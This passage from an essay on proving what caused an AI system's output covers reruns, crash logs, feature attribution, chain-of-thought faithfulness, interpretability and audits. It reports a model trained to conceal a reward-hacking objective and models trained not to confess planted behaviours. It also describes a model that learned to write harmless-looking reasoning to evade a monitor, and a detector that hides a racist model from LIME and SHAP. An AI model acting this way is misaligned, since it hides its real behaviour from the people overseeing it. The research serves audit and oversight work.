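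Reruns can also help with the but-for question. Suppose the expert runs the conversation 1,000 times on a version trained with more examples about kidney disease, and the dangerous dose appears 8 times instead of 30. On the same assumption as for the missing safety filter, the chance that the extra training would have prevented this reply is

(30 − 8) / 30 ≈ 73 percent.

That is well above 50 percent, but both counts are small, so the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 42 to 88 percent. With 10,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 66 to 79 percent. Since reruns require few resources, an expert who stops at 1,000 should have to explain why. Even with more runs, the expert would need to test several retrained versions.

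Whoever does the testing can choose which results to show. Thirty screenshots of dangerous replies look the same whether a lawyer ran the conversation 40 times or 40,000 times. Selective evidence was at issue in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California copyright case in which a group of authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. They submitted summaries of the books that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI asked for the account settings and for the tests that had not supported the authors' claims. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2024), OpenAI called the published examples "cherry-picked", and in June 2024 a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over all the results and the settings.

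The authors objected, and in August 2024 District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín agreed with them. She held that the prompts were opinion work product, material that reveals how a lawyer thinks about a case. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs* (2024) quotes her as calling such material "virtually undiscoverable". Inside Class Actions (2026) finds that the few later rulings on AI prompts also depend on whether the prompts count as work product.

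The ruling protects lawyers who explore a chatbot while preparing a case, with good reason. It also means that examples attached to a complaint show that an output can occur but not how often. To prove a rate, the man in the dosing case needs a testifying expert, because US federal rules require such an expert to disclose the data behind an opinion. The two sides could also agree beforehand on the model version, the settings, the number of runs and who will mark the replies.

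### Logs from two fatal crashes

Investigators can use a good log to explain an output without rerunning the system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, had to rely on Uber for data on how the car was operating, Fortune (2018) reported.

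The data showed that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Fortune (2019), the system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. The labels alternated between "vehicle" and "other" before the system settled on "bicycle" in the last few seconds. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a newly detected object and did not determine that she was crossing the road. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian". The system's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

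This explains one output on one occasion, and it leads to design choices that a court could judge. Uber also gave the NTSB a but-for comparison, saying that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB nevertheless named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone.

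The log was informative because Uber's engineers had built the system in stages, which passed on labels and predicted paths that people can read. A chatbot has no such stages between the question and the answer. A complete log of the dosing conversation would contain the input, the settings and the reply, but no entry showing that the model had ignored the kidney disease.

The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla* was nearly lost. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he bent down to look for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the car sent a "collision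 snapshot" to Tesla's servers within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla then said for years that it did not have the data.

In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Within minutes, a hacker working for them found the snapshot in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the company had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

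The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a distance the car would cover in roughly 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour. It still planned a path straight through the parked vehicle. Both sides used this evidence at the trial. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been paying attention, and the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

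The log could not show which design would have prevented the crash. On that question, the plaintiffs pointed to three features the car lacked: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which lists these features and supports Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee had overridden the safety features by pressing the accelerator.

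In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work in use. Other articles will require the companies that make and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products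 already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 12 would probably not help the man in the dosing case, because asking a general-purpose chatbot about a painkiller does not make it high-risk. It might help him if the company had sold the chatbot as a medical device. Even then, the article does not require the log to include the model version, the hidden instructions or the seed. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Where the law requires a log and the company has none, an EU court may in some circumstances presume that the product was defective.

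Six months is also short compared with a lawsuit. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* recovered the snapshot five and a half years after the crash.

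## Do after-the-fact explanations report the real cause of an output?

Even with a log of what a system received and what it answered, we may not know why the input led to that answer. Companies can offer an explanation afterwards. A bank might give a rejected applicant a score for each fact about her, or tell her that a higher income would have changed the decision. A chatbot company might point to the reasoning text its model wrote before the answer.

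An after-the-fact explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the cause. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that caused the output, and anyone who can run the model can test this. If a bank says its model refused an applicant because of her income, a tester can raise the income, leave everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still refuses her, her income was not a but-for cause of the refusal.

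### How LIME scores the parts of an input

The engineer in the dosing case deleted the words about the man's kidneys and looked for a change. A method called LIME does something similar for every part of an input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It is a form of feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. For a program that sorts texts into classes, LIME works as follows:

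1. It deletes a random selection of words from the text, and repeats this until it has thousands of variants.
2. It runs the model on each variant and records the probability that the model gives to the class in question.
3. It gives more weight to variants that are close to the original text.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts those probabilities by adding up one number for each word present. Only a few words may have a number other than zero.

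Those numbers are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

as small as possible, where f(z) is the model's output for variant z, g(z) is the formula's prediction and π(z) is the weight. With photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94 percent of new test messages correctly. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. An expert might use LIME in the same way to discover that a skin-cancer classifier relies on surgical ink.

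However, the scores describe the formula, which only approximates the model near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a formula of this kind may not explain the model faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even there. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the formula matches the model's outputs on the variants. A lawyer can ask for that figure before arguing about the scores.

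### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), took their scores from game theory. Shapley values are a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a baseline, a reference case chosen for comparison. Starting from the baseline, the method switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the change it makes. The credit can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

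score of input i = average over all orders of [ output just after switching i − output just before ].

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one score per input, only their method, SHAP, has three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when its contribution grows.

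Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan only if the applicant has both a low income and a missed payment. To explain the refusal of an applicant with both problems, the method starts from a baseline applicant with neither and adds the problems one at a time. Whichever problem it adds second produces the refusal, so averaging over the two orders attributes half of the refusal to each problem.

If the baseline is instead an applicant with a low income and no missed payment, (1,0), her income already matches it. Income therefore changes nothing in either order, and the missed payment gets all the credit. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, but the bank could truthfully report that her income accounted for half of the refusal or for none of it, depending on the baseline.

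Readers can also mistake half the credit for half the responsibility. Suppose a second bank's model refuses anyone who has either problem. For the same applicant and the baseline (0,0), the method gives all the credit to whichever problem it switches first, so each problem again gets half on average.

| | First bank: refuses only if both problems are present | Second bank: refuses if either problem is present |
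|---|---|---|
| Score for low income | ½ | ½ |
| Score for missed payment | ½ | ½ |
| Decision if only the income were higher | Acceptance | Refusal |
| Decision if only the missed payment were absent | Acceptance | Refusal |

Each problem is a but-for cause of the refusal at the first bank, but neither is at the second. A court would need two reruns to distinguish the banks, because their scores would not show the difference.

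### What the impossibility theorem covers

The two banks are an instance of a general result that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The result applies to methods with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference from the baseline. Second, if a model only adds up separate effects, each input's score must depend only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

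Suppose someone uses an applicant's income score to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of a loan. Let a be the probability of a correct answer in the worst case among models where it would raise the chance, and b the same among models where it would lower it. For any way of reading the score,

a + b ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves a = b = ½, so nobody can guarantee a better result from the score alone. The proof uses two models that react to income in opposite ways near this applicant but produce the same score. The scores can match because they also depend on how each model behaves at the baseline, far from the applicant.

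The theorem concerns the worst case, and models trained in practice might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and comparing the explanation methods' scores with how the outputs changed when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether an input had much effect and in which direction. On simple tables of data, LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but that test scored single pixels, so it is weaker evidence about methods that highlight whole regions.

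These mistakes can matter in practice. Even a Shapley value of zero does not establish that an eligibility rule had no effect on a clinical trial's result, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that drew this conclusion from values near zero. They recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it many times.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution. It proves that scores for single inputs fail even for some very simple functions whose output depends on a combination of inputs, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. At the first bank, a useful report would state that the two problems lead to a refusal only when they occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes networks that attribute their own outputs to groups of inputs, so it is more useful to a developer choosing a design than to an expert examining a network already on the market.

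### Explanations that stay the same when the model changes

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a feature attribution for a photograph that highlights the supposedly important pixels. The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the second trains a network on random labels. Some methods produced much the same map despite these changes.

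*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. One of the networks had been trained on handwritten digits with random labels and identified their true values no better than random guessing. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking explanation of why it had recognised a zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a map in which the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout the randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to edge detection, which finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A jury that saw a map tracing a pedestrian's outline might conclude that a car's network had recognised her, even if the outline came only from the photograph.

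These results concern methods from 2018 and earlier, but an expert can run the same checks on any newer method. Passing them is only a minimum requirement. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues found a similar weakness in Shapley values. They trained one classifier on breast-cancer data, reaching 96 percent accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

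### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

A company can hide the real basis of its model's decisions from LIME and SHAP, because these methods run the model on artificial cases that a program can often recognise. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), using records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They built a model that labelled defendants as high-risk purely because they were African American, then added a detector that sent any case it identified as artificial to a second, harmless model. The first model still labelled real defendants by race, but LIME and SHAP mostly received the second model's outputs.

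LIME then ranked an irrelevant input first for every defendant in the test set. In one example, the score for race went from −0.42 to zero. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, but race still dropped from first place for 84 percent of defendants. The model disguised from SHAP also matched the original on only 91 percent of real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

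The model that fooled LIME labeled every African American defendant high-risk and no one else, so counting its real decisions by race would have exposed it. An expert with access to the code might also find the detector.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can get an explanation that suits it without cheating, by choosing among many respectable methods, settings and reference cases. They used four methods to explain one model's result for one person and got four clearly different sets of scores. The company also chooses the model. On a set of diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but their explanations could still differ for a patient on whom they agreed. Bordt and colleagues maintain that nobody can show that one of these explanations is the correct one, because a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision.

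Using several explanation methods does not solve the problem. Fresz and colleagues note that agreement between methods can be a sign of correctness, but that there is no established way to proceed when they disagree.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a lawsuit, but someone has to think of what to test, and scores can help with that, as they did with the word "Posting". Bordt and colleagues also see a use for such explanations when everyone wants to find the fault, for instance when engineers are repairing their own product.

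### "With a higher income you would have been accepted"

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Fresz and colleagues give the example of telling a rejected applicant that five years in work would have secured the loan. They credit the idea to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who wanted to give people advice they could act on while keeping the workings of the model secret. Software finds such a change by searching for a similar case with a different result:

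choose x′ to make the distance between x and x′ small, provided that f(x′) differs from f(x).

Here x is the applicant's record and x′ is the altered one. Running the model once on x′ checks the claim without approximation. "With a higher income you would have been accepted" is true at the first bank and false at the second, so checking it answers the but-for question that the Shapley values did not.

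At the first bank, it is also true that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. Real models use more than two inputs, and the number of such true statements grows quickly as inputs are added. Using a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. The bank chooses how the software compares, say, €1,000 of income with a year in a job, and that choice determines which explanation counts as the nearest. The bank could truthfully tell a woman about her income and leave out that the model would have accepted a man with the same record. A claimant therefore gains more from the right to propose changes of her own than from the one explanation the bank selects.

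These explanations also often fail for models other than the one that produced them. Bordt and colleagues tested counterfactuals that worked for one credit model on another model that had reached the same decision, and fewer than half still worked. If a bank replaces its model, a rejected applicant who followed the bank's earlier advice may be rejected again.

A counterfactual explanation also cannot include factors missing from the model's data. Bordt and colleagues describe a system that predicts a disease from facts such as age and blood pressure. An explanation might name the patient's age even though smoking, which the data did not record, caused the disease. The explanation can accurately describe how the model made its prediction while giving the wrong cause for the patient's disease.

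The main difficulty for an injured person is that the explanation is based on changing the user's words rather than the company's conduct. In the dosing case, the company might show that the chatbot would have given a warning if the man had written "chronic kidney disease" instead of "weak kidneys", which could support an argument that he was partly at fault. But a negligence claim depends on what reply he would have received if the company had taken care, so the expert has to keep his words the same, change the company's conduct and compare many reruns of each version.

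### Does a chain of thought show how the model got there?

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It exists before the output does, so it is not strictly an after-the-fact explanation, but people read it as one when something has gone wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), set four conditions for such a text to be faithful:

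- **Causal relevance.** Every step matters. If a step can turn into its opposite without affecting the answer, it is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer depends on the reasoning in the text, and the text is not a justification for an answer that has other causes.
- **Completeness.** The text includes all the critical causes, though it need not include every calculation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

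They apply the last condition less strictly because a model can reason badly. A court doesn't need that condition, since a claimant may be looking for a faithful account of bad reasoning.

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is complete by adding a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a suggested answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reported by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. The results still show that a fluent, detailed chain of thought can leave out the factor that decided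 the answer.

In an older experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models an unstated hint by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models often picked that position for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the position and gave other grounds for the wrong answers.

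Some written explanations contain evidence that they don't report how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may give the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, in the next step without acknowledging the error. The final answer is right, but it cannot have come from the steps as written. A reader can spot this without access to the model. Other shortcuts leave the text coherent, and finding them requires methods that look inside the network.

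Despite such findings, researchers often treat these texts as explanations. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and used GPT-4o to classify them. In 21.7 percent, a method or a safety argument depended on the text being faithful. The share was higher for medical AI (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), where errors can injure people. The overall figure is approximate. When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, 80 percent of their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale, and GPT-4o tended to find dependence where they did not. An expert witness who uses a medical system's reasoning text to defend it could probably cite published work that relies on such text in the same way. The other side should ask whether anyone tested if the text was faithful.

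### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint tests. They argue that a network computes many things in parallel and a short text has to leave most of them out, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They repeated the usual test on three small models, and it marked at least 80 percent of the texts as unfaithful. They then examined those texts in other ways.

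In one test, researchers replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 72 percent with larger models. In another test, they sampled many reasoning texts for the same question and looked for at least one that mentioned the hint. With 16 texts and the professor's hint, the chance of finding one rose to almost 90 percent for one small model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question, extra samples hardly raised that chance for the small models.

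They also separated the hint's direct effect from its indirect effect through the reasoning text. Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10 percent. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises it to 30 percent, so the direct effect is 20 points. Removing the hint but keeping the text the model wrote with the hint present gives 40 percent, so the indirect effect is 30 points. In the real experiments with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models, so the texts carried some of the hint's influence even though they did not mention it.

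Zaman and Srivastava report that the program they used to decide whether a text mentioned the hint was often wrong and missed about two thirds of the mentions. They repeated two of their tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Researchers have shown that the usual hint test cannot measure faithfulness on its own. If a hint can affect an output through a reasoning text that never mentions it, so can an applicant's race or sex. A hiring company therefore cannot prove in court that sex played no part by pointing out that the reasoning text doesn't mention it. It would have to change the sex in the application and rerun the model, as it would to test any other explanation.

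The hints a reasoning text mentions can be more useful than its omissions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that words acknowledging a hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. Such word counts overstate reliance on hints, because a text can mention a hint without using it. Still, an investigator who sees only the answer may miss a lead in the reasoning text, so a lawyer's request to preserve the logs should cover both.

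Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning texts are useful for monitoring, since a program can scan them and catch some problems even if some texts are incomplete. They also accept that a model may need the written steps to answer a hard question, which makes the text part of the cause. Giving the standard dose of a common painkiller is probably not that hard, since a model can do it without writing any steps first.

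Training can make a model's reasoning text unreliable as evidence. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Bowen Baker and colleagues based part of a model's training reward on monitoring of its reasoning text. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the behaviour that the monitor was meant to catch. An expert should therefore find out whether the company rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning text during training.

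### A witness's account or a record?

A chain of thought is a reliable record only of the words that the model produced and then used as input for the rest of its reply. Any reasons it gives may be inaccurate, like a witness's account of their own choices. Courts hear such accounts even though the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people can give plausible but inaccurate reasons for what they do.

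Barez and colleagues nevertheless want a stricter standard for models than for people. A lawyer can confront a human witness with documents, but people often accept a model's written reasoning without a similar check. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to produce text that omits the real causes of its output. Researchers may also inspect and alter a model in ways that would not be allowed with a person.

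The last point lets a court test a model in a way that it cannot test a witness. Suppose the log in the dosing case contains the sentence "The user mentions weak kidneys, but the standard adult dose should be fine." An expert can let the model continue from that point 1,000 times, then delete the sentence and run it another 1,000 times. If the dangerous dose appears 600 times with the sentence and 40 times without it, the sentence made a large difference. If the counts are 600 and 590, the cause is something else. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, which could itself change the answer, so the expert should also try several natural rewordings of the sentence.

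Barez and colleagues argue that if these texts are widely known to be unreliable, their unreliability is a foreseeable risk that the company has to deal with, at least by telling users. This answers a defence the company might raise, that nobody should have trusted such a text because everyone knows they are unreliable.

The chatbot's later explanation of why it recommended that dose is weaker evidence than the original reasoning text. The model generates this explanation from the conversation so far, after it has recommended the dose, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the recommendation. Asking again may also produce a different reason.

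## Can the cause of an output be found inside the network?

An expert with access to a model's parameters can look for the cause of an output without relying on what the model writes about itself. A computer can record every number the network calculates while producing the output, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability search those numbers for the computations that produced the behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe three steps: take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. They consider a network's decisions understood only if the knowledge has a practical use, such as predicting how the network will respond to untested inputs.

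### Why single neurons are hard to read

The smallest obvious part of a network is a neuron, which computes one of the sums in a layer and applies the layer's simple rule to it. Neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so an expert usually can't find one neuron that is active only for kidney disease and another only for requests about doses. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them, which researchers call superposition.

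Imagine a model with two neurons and three concepts. The first neuron is active for texts about kidneys and for texts about football, so an expert who looked only at that neuron could not tell which subject had come up. Simple combinations of the two neurons separate the subjects, if negative results count as zero:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Kidneys" = n₁ − n₂ | "Taxes" = n₂ − n₁ | "Football" = n₁ + n₂ − 1 |
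|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Football | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kidneys and taxes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This approach works as long as a text involves few concepts at once, but the last row shows that a text combining two concepts that rarely appear together looks like a text about football.

### How researchers train a readable replacement

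Nobody knows in advance which concepts a real model uses, so researchers train a second network to find useful combinations of neurons. The most common type is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer, written h, turns them into a much longer list f, and tries to rebuild the original from that list:

f = φ(A h + a)

ĥ = B f + b

Here A, B, a and b are the autoencoder's own parameters, and φ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry in f is called a feature. (In feature attribution the word means a part of the input, but here it means a part of the second network.) Training makes this sum small:

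‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the active features).

The first term measures how far the copy ĥ is from the original. The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features for any one text. Without the penalty, all the features could be active at once and would be no easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts for which a feature is most active and write a label for it, such as "Texas".

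Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers that process each token separately. A transcoder uses the same two equations as an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of one of these per-token layers from that layer's input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs the model's activations at one point.

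Autoencoders and transcoders are replacement networks, so an expert who reads their features is describing the replacement. That description applies to the original model only as far as the replacement matches it.

### From features to an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. To see how the active features produce a particular token, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which arrows link the input to features, features to each other, and features to the output. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

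arrow from s to t = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t,

and the total input to t is the sum of the arrows that lead into it. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 5, and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, the arrow has a strength of 2.

The contributions add up exactly only because the researchers, as a simplification, hold the attention pattern fixed for the prompt they are studying and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's. The attention pattern determines which earlier tokens the network draws on. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

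### Switching features off and on

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activity of some features while the original model is running and seeing what it writes. In the companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

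Lindsey and colleagues tested an example close to the dosing case. They described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abnormal liver tests and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had also been active. The researchers stress that this was a textbook case. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared possible diagnoses.

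The researchers also traced a falsehood that nobody had planted. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the model's features make it decline to answer, and these are active by default. Other features, linked to familiar names, suppress them. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of these familiar-name features, although the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

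A familiar author's name may be one cause of invented references, which the statistical theory of Kalai and Vempala did not explain. However, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise or lower the activity of features far beyond the normal range to get such effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. A lawyer should ask how far outside the normal range an expert had to go to change the output.

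### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as a biased sample of successes, and say even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The figure comes from one model, now two years old, and depends on what the researchers found satisfying. It still gives a court a useful starting point. If an expert presents a clear graph, the other side should ask how many attempts failed.

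The replacement networks also differ considerably from the original models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a transcoder in place of the processing layers of a smaller, 18-layer model, without corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 percent of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence. The graphs did better at predicting how features affect one another. The researchers ranked pairs of features by their influence in the graph and by the measured effect of an intervention, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

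Some failures are predictable from the method:

- **Attention.** Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the model picked option B. The graph linked the answer to the option marked as correct, but it could not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention pattern.
- **Gaps in the replacement.** When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled letters, nearly everything in that part of the graph was correction terms, which have no readable meaning.
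- **Inactive features.** A graph includes only active features, so it can leave out the reason why something did not happen.
- **Wrong labels.** In sums such as 36 + 59, one feature responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9. From sample texts alone, the researchers had at first taken it for a feature of any sum ending in 5.

A transcoder can match the model's behaviour and still misrepresent how the model produces its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that in a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew, a transcoder could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. Training a transcoder to use few features can encourage this. An expert who relied on such a graph could predict the output correctly but be wrong about how the model produced it.

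More recent work aims to save labour. *ADAG* (2026) presents a program that traces a graph, groups its features and writes the descriptions. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies systems that answer from retrieved documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers that are unfaithful to the documents, and uses this difference to flag suspect answers. A court could learn from such a flag that an answer resembles known errors, but not what caused the answer.

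### Can an audit find a hidden tendency?

Interpretability methods can also help investigators look for a kind of output before they have an example of it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers and that companies often use to train chatbots. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained the language model to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

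Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model with attribution graphs. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scoring biases were active in every conversation with a user, even on unrelated subjects, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". Yet the graph showed stronger paths to "Chocolate" that did not pass through these features, apparently because the model had also learned in training to mention chocolate in any recipe. One output can therefore have several causes inside the network, and an expert who finds one should not present it as the only cause.

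A single audit with four teams is weak evidence of how often such methods succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing references or agreeing with users who were wrong, and the researchers trained all 56 not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write the openings of many texts, and the agent read how the altered model continued them.

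Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. One version of the model criticised laws on AI whenever a user mentioned a specific bill. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with the chat interface, eight with an autoencoder, and 15 with tools that only varied the prompts. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI regulation. In another version, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced relevant features, but the agent did not work out what they meant.

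These results matter when a company cites a clean audit in its defence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a chatbot has a certain hidden flaw, and an audit would find the flaw 58 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the flaw is there is

0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5 percent.

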